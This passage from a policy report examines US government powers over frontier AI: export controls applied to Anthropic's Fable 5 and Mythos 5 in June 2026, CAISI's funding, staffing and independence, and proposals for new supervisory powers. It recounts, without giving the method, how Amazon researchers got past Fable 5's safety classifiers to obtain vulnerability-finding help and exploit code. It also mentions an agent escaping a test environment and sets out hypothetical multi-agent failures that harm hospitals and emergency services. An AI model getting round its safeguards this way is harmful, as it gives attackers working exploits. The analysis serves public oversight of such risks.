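Funding conditions could apply earlier, because the government can set them before a company starts work. If Congress subsidised a developer's data centre, for instance, NIST could write terms that required tests before release and incident reports, and the Commerce Secretary could recover the subsidy if the company broke them. But the largest AI developers have raised most of their money from private investors, so a company that disliked the terms could turn down the subsidy and build the data centre anyway.

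## The compulsory powers elsewhere in the Commerce Department

BIS, the bureau Congress chose to enforce the fastener law, has far stronger powers than NIST. It administers US export controls, the rules on what people may sell or send abroad, and like NIST it answers to the Commerce Secretary. In June 2026 the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used those controls against Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched the models off worldwide within hours of receiving his letter. The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is separate from NIST's organic act.

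### Licences and letters

The 2018 Act covers goods, software and technology. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021) counts sending an item out of the country "in any manner" as an export. It also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India.

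BIS keeps a list of controlled items and decides who needs a licence to export them. Changing the list takes time, so the Act also lets the Commerce Department tell one company, "individually by specific notice", that it needs a licence. This notice, called an is-informed letter, binds the company on receipt and need not be made public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public rules.

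The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send the letter only on certain grounds. Under its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, one ground is that BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, will get the item. The regulation defines the forbidden use narrowly, as work on weapons and other military items that supports such a service. A company may apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

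A person who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years and pay a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and bar a company from exporting.

Challenging a letter in court is difficult. Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how judges review them. But *50 USC 4821* exempts export controls from most of that law, so a company ordinarily cannot sue because BIS skipped public comment or reasoned badly. It can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court suggested that claims that an agency exceeded a statute are unlikely to succeed, comparing them to a "Hail Mary pass",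 a desperate long throw in American football.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, then found a way round them. They got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

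The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded when officials called on Friday 12 June. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request for repairs seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the officials had given no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

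Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick cited export law and threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

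Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the order also covered the company's foreign staff, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations he had relied on, who had prepared them, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order.

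Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 went back to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic kept negotiating with the government about its other partners.

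The controls were lifted with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. By imposing an export control and then offering to remove it, Lutnick obtained promises about how a developer runs its business, including its business with Americans.

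Legion's lawyers dropped the case after the models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### What CAISI tested

In its account of the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The new safeguards include a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

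Anthropic did not give dates for the tests, so CAISI may have examined the original safeguards before the launch, after the order, or both. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute took part in weeks of testing before the release. It did not name the American office, but CAISI is the most likely candidate. CAISI appears to have published nothing about either model, so the only description of its findings comes from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

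If that description is accurate, the department's testers thought well of safeguards that the Secretary had treated as a threat to national security. Both could have been right, since good safeguards can still have a weakness. But the public record doesn't show whether anyone at BIS consulted CAISI before 12 June. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach a hostile military. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that he also posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new models.

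### A dangerous jailbreak or a routine one

The administration's fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to get the "operability of a cyber weapon" out of Fable 5, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

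Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and exposed nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although CyberScoop also described the capabilities in Amazon's report as "not cutting-edge". The comparison with Kimi also matters legally because Congress declared in the 2018 Act that one country's controls are generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources. The Act told the Secretary to set up a process for assessing whether foreign equivalents make a control ineffective.

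Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of powerful models by a qualified third party. The company's statement of 12 June accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The is-informed letter met none of those requirements. It was confidential, applied no published standard, and bound one company while its competitors kept selling models that could apparently do the same things.

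That last feature made Anthropic's critics and defenders equally suspicious of each other. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and the two were still in court over the label in June. The order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but this is hard for an agency to prove when it doesn't have to explain why it chose its target.

### Doubts about the letter's scope

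Lutnick cited two legal grounds, the regulation on military intelligence and section 4817 of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawyers found problems with both grounds.

The regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. The department could answer that a Russian officer can open an account under a false name or buy access through a company in a friendly country, so a narrower ban would not reliably keep such people out. To defend the order this way, the department would have to show that Fable 5's own safeguards were too weak to stop such a person, which the two sides disputed.

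Section 4817 applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. The House members asked whether the department had followed that process. Nobody outside the government had seen any sign of a comment period for Anthropic's models, which had been on sale for three days.

The hardest question is whether using a model is an export. A customer of Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud suppliers. BIS told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

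The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, access looks more like a technology transfer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because export rules do not treat finished programs given to foreigners in the United States as deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from a program to its source code.

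A model's individual answers might be a better target for controls. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and an answer containing working attack code could qualify. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the department's authority "plausible" partly for this reason. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves, not a category of answers.

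Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress protected from sanctions under a separate emergency-powers law. The Harvard essay treats export controls as lacking this protection. Yet section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act generally forbids the Secretary to control items that the emergency-powers law exempts, so Legion's argument may have been stronger than the essay allowed. A court would still have had to decide whether an AI model counts as "informational materials".

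### The reporting rule of 2024

BIS had earlier tried to use the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their work, as Biden had ordered in 2023. In September 2024, after running a pilot survey, it published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The rule would have covered American companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had then reached, or that held very large computing clusters. They would have told BIS every quarter about such work, including plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about:

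- how they were training their models;
- how they protected the models from theft, physically and online;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, such as helping to build a weapon;
- other matters of safety and reliability.

Companies that failed to answer would have risked civil and criminal penalties. The last item was broad enough for BIS to ask about an AI agent that had escaped from a test environment, but the rule did not require companies to report an escape when it happened. A quarterly report could have arrived weeks too late to help people the agent had harmed.

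BIS had not made the rule final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. Such a rule would let the department get regular information from developers without waiting for them to sign agreements with CAISI. A later president could try again under the same Act if Congress keeps the relevant part in force.

### BIS and the five powers

BIS holds some version of all five supervisory powers under the 2018 Act. Its power to get information is particularly strong, because *50 USC 4820* lets the Secretary demand records from anyone subject to the Act and issue subpoenas.

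| Power | What BIS can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To compel information | Demand records and subpoena witnesses | The demand must serve export control |
| To inspect or test without consent | Inspect, search and seize controlled items | The Act gives no clear right to run safety tests on a developer's model |
| To set binding rules | Write export regulations and attach conditions to licences | The rules concern exports and a few activities linked to weapons or foreign spies |
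| To order a correction or halt | Stop exports of a named item by letter | BIS cannot order a repair, though it can withhold a licence until the company makes one |
| To penalise | Fine companies and bar them from exporting | The company must have broken export law |

Of these powers, AI developers noticed the power to halt in June, when the department used it on the same day as its first phone call. A regulator that had to publish a proposal and read comments could not have acted that quickly. The department could because it left out steps that would have let other people check the decision. Public evidence suggests that the department's own AI testers had no formal role either.

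### Harm inside the United States

Suppose a hospital group in Ohio lets an AI agent adjust patients' medication, and the agent repeatedly makes dangerous mistakes. The developer, the hospital's staff and the patients are all American, and the model runs on servers in Virginia. Nobody has sent anything abroad or released technology to a foreigner, so BIS has no export to license. The Secretary may also use the Act's powers only to further a list of national security and foreign policy aims, which does not include patient safety.

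Lutnick's order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. After the order, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their users were foreign nationals and which models those users could reach. If developers build reliable nationality checks, they could obey the next such order by cutting off foreigners alone. American criminals would keep access to the dangerous model, so better compliance would make BIS less useful as a domestic safety regulator.

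Parts of the Act cover conduct that involves no export. BIS can require licences for Americans' activities that support chemical or biological weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence, as described in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). A Secretary might try to stretch this power to cover a company whose model helps people make pathogens. The power would not cover a model that is merely unreliable, or an agent that breaks into computers because its developer tested it carelessly.

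BIS can also use emergency-powers law to block technology from foreign adversaries in the domestic market. In June 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The same power might keep a Chinese AI service out of American offices, but it would not apply to a model made in San Francisco.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in Lawfare that US export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI, and that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June episode supports their first claim, because a user in Shanghai could have got the same attack code from Kimi while Fable 5 was switched off.

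### Failures among many agents

Export control works by naming an item and the person who may not export it, but some of the failures that worry AI researchers have no single item or person at fault. For example, a retailer, its suppliers and several shipping companies might all use AI agents to negotiate prices and book deliveries. Even if each agent followed its instructions, the agents could react to one another's orders so quickly that they booked all the available lorries and left hospitals without supplies. Several developers made the models, and each model might pass every test on its own.

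BIS could subpoena the companies' logs only if it had an export question to investigate. It could send a letter about one model, but the fault is in how the agents interact, and neither the Act nor the regulations govern how agents behave toward one another. BIS also could not require the companies to agree on a booking limit or a common stop signal.

A letter about a widely used model would still considerably disrupt such a network. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might have to control access through autonomous agents and internal tools as well as direct logins. If an American retailer's agent ran on Fable 5 and answered a question from a Canadian supplier's agent, the retailer might have given a foreign person access without any human noticing.

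The retailer would then have to find every place where its systems called the controlled model, including any that chose a model automatically. Its easiest remedy would be to switch the agent to a different model, which the June order did not prohibit, and the agents could then go on outbidding one another for lorries.

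## How NIST's culture, budget and place in government limit CAISI

No statute stops CAISI from publishing its evaluations, tripling its staff or advising the Commerce Secretary before he sends a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. CAISI fell short on all three during the year, mostly because of money and politics. NIST's working habits, which suit a laboratory better than a regulator, also play a part.

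### Drafts, comments and confidences

NIST depends on people trusting its voluntary documents, and it earns much of that trust by working in public. For the AI Risk Management Framework, its staff asked for ideas in 2021, held workshops and published two drafts, and more than 240 organisations sent in comments. A company that has argued over the wording of a guide is more likely to use it, but a guide written to satisfy so many organisations will rarely include steps that are expensive for any of them.

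NIST has also invited outsiders to attack proposed standards before adopting them. In 1997 it asked cryptographers from any country to propose a new standard cipher, and the competitors then tried to break one another's designs. In 2000 NIST chose an entry by two Belgians. Banks and phone makers around the world now use that cipher, most without a legal duty to.

NIST lost some of this trust in September 2013, when newspapers reported that the NSA had put a weakness into another encryption standard, which NIST had published in 2006. The reports drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST told people to stop using the suspect method, and outside advisers later urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA. AI testing could now raise the same worry about NSA influence, given the NSA director's role under Executive Order 14409.

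NIST is open about its methods but protects the identity of those who supply its data. In 2013 it sent 108 crime laboratories the same invented cases to test how well they interpreted mixtures of several people's DNA. In one case, 74 of them wrongly included a person whose DNA was not in the sample. NIST published the error rate but did not name the laboratories, many of which would surely have refused to take part otherwise. As a result, a defendant convicted on one laboratory's evidence could not learn from the study whether that laboratory had made the error.

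### Candour under a regulator

CAISI has a similar understanding with AI developers. The main argument for keeping its tests voluntary is that developers would show CAISI less if it could punish them. The experience of several agencies that both measure and regulate supports only part of this argument.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't need carmakers' cooperation for its crash tests, because it buys the cars from dealers. CAISI does much the same when it downloads an open-weight model. When only the manufacturer knows about a defect, the law requires the company to report it within five working days of identifying it.

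That duty has not always led companies to report everything. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the agency, which later fined the company $1.5 million. The threat of a penalty did not prevent the omission, but the agency could punish it. A developer that hid something comparable from CAISI would at most have broken an agreement.

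Evidence from aviation supports the argument better. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many distrusted the offer because the FAA could suspend their licences. The next year the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no authority over pilots. NASA's staff remove the names from each report, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

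Enforcement therefore seems to discourage people from volunteering information, while making little difference to what inspectors can find themselves. An AI law could require developers to hand over incident logs and safety test results, but it could hardly require an engineer to mention an odd result that might mean nothing. CAISI would probably lose such reports if it became an enforcer, unless another body collected them, as NASA does for pilots.

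### The battery additive of 1953

Political pressure on the agency long predates AI. Around 1950 a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, was selling AD-X2, a powder he claimed would revive worn-out car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards had tested similar additives for years and found them useless, and its tests of AD-X2 gave the same result. Ritchie complained to Congress, and several senators took his side.

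In February 1953 the Post Office declared Ritchie's mail-order business a fraud and stopped delivering its mail. Sinclair Weeks, Commerce Secretary in the new Eisenhower administration, had the order suspended and then asked the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told a Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place", by which he meant, roughly, the evidence of satisfied customers.

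Scientists across the country protested, and hundreds of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. In April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and in August he made the reinstatement permanent. The academy's reviewers later endorsed the Bureau's work and found no merit in AD-X2. Astin remained director until 1969.

The Bureau's victory was only partial. The Post Office dropped its order against Ritchie, and Weeks's department took over the non-technical decisions about testing commercial products. The case also gave the director no new legal protection, and a president can still dismiss the head of NIST at any time.

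Astin survived because he led a 52-year-old institution with thousands of employees whose departure would have hurt the government. CAISI is three years old and has far fewer staff. It also tests the products of some of the richest companies in the world, while Astin's opponent was a small firm selling powder by mail. If a CAISI test result angered a president, its head could expect much less help.

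### Money and staff

ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. Other reported figures measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI in fiscal year 2026 | Appropriated, as a maximum |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year loan | Available in 2026 |
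| $20 million | CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act | Proposed in a House bill |
| $55 million | NIST's AI research and measurement | Appropriated, as a minimum |
| $100 million | CAISI under the Great American AI Act | Proposed in a draft bill |

In the statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI efforts through CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million without ignoring Congress.

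The loan, for $10 million over two years, comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding and puts British funding at almost six times as much. That is consistent with the eight-to-one ratio, since both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

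Transformer also found that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people. Its budget would not allow many more, because if each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

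Keeping experienced AI researchers is difficult because most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and AI companies pay several times as much. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. The company hired several former Biden officials, and Fortune (2026) suggested that this may have soured its relations with Trump's advisers. CAISI staff who expect to work for a developer one day may also hesitate to embarrass it.

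Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee promised support for research on AI, quantum science, weather and other "strategic fields" at three agencies, including NIST, in the introduction to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, but that promise commits no money to CAISI. The committee did propose a specific amount for BIS, $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 40 times CAISI's current appropriation.

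The House bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programmes, excluding local projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The House and Senate have not yet agreed on funding, so agencies are working under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually hold spending near the previous year's level, so CAISI cannot plan on hiring more testers.

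### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House had him removed four days later. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Unlike Astin, Burns was not accused of getting a test wrong, and he did not return.

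The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. In April, a spokesman told The Daily Signal that the department had selected Fall as "the next Director". Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported a department official's claim that everyone had understood from the start that the job was temporary, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's statement.

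Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask about both departures. Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, but he also wrote in the letter that Fall had resigned. The public record does not show which is right.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then also became acting head of CAISI. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director only two weeks earlier. In July officials expected to name a permanent head of CAISI within weeks, but they had not done so by 8 November. Raman's Senate confirmation gives him more standing than most heads of CAISI would have, but he also has to run the rest of NIST, including laboratories that work on subjects from atomic clocks to fire safety.

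### Evaluations that stay inside government

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the decision had intensified debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models. The instruction is not public, so its exact terms are unknown.

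The administration still allowed CAISI to publish some work afterwards. On 17 July CAISI released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged the model's general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. That month CAISI and its British counterpart also published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model.

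Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models have narrowed. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government claims. Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer publishes such results, although Trump's own AI Action Plan called for them "as appropriate". He argued that this omission was especially risky because Chinese models were improving quickly.

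Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how well an American model finds flaws in power-grid software might show an attacker which tool to use. The argument is weaker for general capability scores, which private testers publish anyway. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) describes a letter of 30 June to two White House officials, in which the Republican senator praised the NSA's expertise but asked the officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI's earlier findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe software.

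The administration has been secretive about the wider programme too. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that in May the department removed, without explanation, a web announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Later in the year the White House's cyber office declined to give the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, key documents about the voluntary testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September, after the non-profit sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

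All this takes away NIST's usual way of correcting its own mistakes. When CAISI published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, outsiders could see how it had reached its scores and dispute the method. Nobody outside the government can do that with a classified score.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Four weeks later ABC News reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

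Critics fear that politics will now shape decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could soften or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told ABC News that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

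The events of June give some support to the hopeful view. CAISI's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company switched it off, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, and described a contest for influence among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) credited the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with helping to reopen communication with Anthropic. CAISI, several levels down in the Commerce Department, had no comparable access to the president.

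Britain's AI institute has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute still publishes its evaluations, so being close to the head of government doesn't have to mean secrecy. However, the British prime minister has not told the institute's staff to stop publishing.

So far the evidence for lost independence is stronger than the evidence for greater influence, which rests mostly on hopes of future access and funding. CAISI had already lost one director to White House intervention, and the administration also halted publication. CAISI could still become both less independent and more influential, with its advice reaching more officials while less of it reaches the public.

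An informal arrangement also makes it less clear who is responsible for CAISI's work. Lutnick and Raman remain CAISI's formal superiors, so Congress can call them to explain its work, but they may not know what White House staff have asked for. The Freedom of Information Act covers NIST but not White House staff whose only job is to advise the president, so a move to such an office could prevent journalists and researchers from obtaining records of some of CAISI's discussions.

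### Which limits a statute could remove

Congress could end the publication halt fairly easily with a law requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set period, with sensitive details in a classified annex for the relevant committees. Changing "may" to "shall" in section 272 for AI evaluations would remove the administration's discretion over most of those evaluations.

A statute could also keep a new Commerce Secretary from closing or reshaping CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre and its current tasks into law. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A more secure status might help CAISI recruit, since few researchers will leave a well-paid job for an office that may not last.

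The director would be harder to protect. Congress could set qualifications and require Senate confirmation, but in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) the Supreme Court held that the president must be free to dismiss the single head of an agency with substantial executive power. The same rule would probably apply to the head of an independent AI regulator, so a president could remove a director in Burns's position as easily there as from an office inside NIST.

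CAISI would also still depend on yearly appropriations, even with a much larger authorisation. Lawmakers wanted to authorise more than $20 million for it in the June bill, but a House procedural rule stopped them, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. Congress could reduce CAISI's dependence on appropriations by letting it charge fees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, though an agency that depends on developers' fees may become reluctant to lose a developer.

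Moving CAISI out of NIST would remove only one of these limits, NIST's habits, and some of those habits are worth keeping. A law could order NIST to act more like an enforcer, but its behaviour might take years to change, since its investigators were slow to use their subpoena power after the World Trade Center attacks. A new agency could hire people with inspection experience from the start, but it would have to earn the trust that makes laboratories and companies willing to show NIST their mistakes.

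Wherever CAISI is placed in government, it will have to recruit people who understand the most advanced models, and most of them work for the companies that CAISI tests. Congress could exempt CAISI's staff from the usual pay limits, as it has done for some financial regulators. That would narrow the salary gap, but developers could still outbid the government for testers they badly wanted.

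## Expanding NIST's mandate or finding a new home for supervision

Congress could pass a law giving any of the five supervisory powers to CAISI or to another agency. In 2026 members of both parties drafted bills for each option, and public pressure on them grew over the summer. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which ARI (2026) published. The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, but did not name an agency to do this.

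Lawmakers were already discussing such powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Two days before the coalition's letter, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block releases, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

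Three bills take widely different approaches. H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law inside NIST. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would use the Energy Department.

| Power | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
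|---|---|---|---|
| To compel information | No | Developers must report serious incidents, and large ones must publish safety plans | Developers must hand over code, training data and model weights on request |
| To inspect or test without consent | No | Licensed private firms examine the largest developers | Developers of advanced models must take part in the department's tests |
| To set binding rules | No | Yes, including minimum requirements for safety plans | The department proposes permanent rules to Congress |
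| To order a correction or halt | No | The Commerce Secretary can halt a model for up to 90 days at a time | A developer outside the programme may not release its model |
| To penalise | No | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a halt | At least $1 million a day |

### An incident with no single culprit

Formal powers are easier to judge against a specific case. Suppose a small software firm in Ohio runs a tool that lets AI agents look after other companies' computer systems and leave warnings for one another on a noticeboard. One night, an agent built on a model from Alder, a large American developer, misreads a fault and posts a warning that someone has stolen a security key.

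Agents built on a model from a smaller American developer, Birch, read the warning and cancel the key, which cuts off every system that uses it. Other agents, running on an open-weight Chinese model that a Texas hosting company has installed on its own servers, detect the outage and restore the old key. Alder's agent detects the key in use and posts its warning again. By morning the loop has repeated thousands of times, and ambulance dispatchers in three states are working with paper and telephones.

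Each agent did roughly what it was instructed to do, and nobody attacked anyone. The evidence is scattered. Alder and Birch have logs of what their models wrote, the Ohio firm has the noticeboard, and the Texas company has the Chinese model's logs. Switching off Alder's model would not stop the loop, because the old warning would stay on the noticeboard and Birch's agents would keep cancelling the key. The quickest fix is to shut down the noticeboard, which belongs to a firm that has never trained a model.

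### New powers for CAISI

The simplest design is to leave the work at NIST and add powers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed something close to this in S. 5061. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST, a public registry of frontier models and incident databases. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and runtime details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that failed to comply would face fines of at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available.

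The main argument for this design is that the government's testers already work at NIST, so Congress would not have to set up and staff a new agency before anyone examined a model. CAISI's employees also know how the developers' systems behave, and some hold security clearances.

The strongest objection to making NIST an enforcer is that it could harm the agency's other work. AI developers might share less with NIST, and so might people outside AI. A hospital's security manager, for example, might hesitate to describe a break-in to NIST's cybersecurity staff even if a different office issues the fines. Warner's bill reduces this problem by giving the model weights to the NSA, but it would leave NIST with the registry and an intelligence agency with the most intrusive power.

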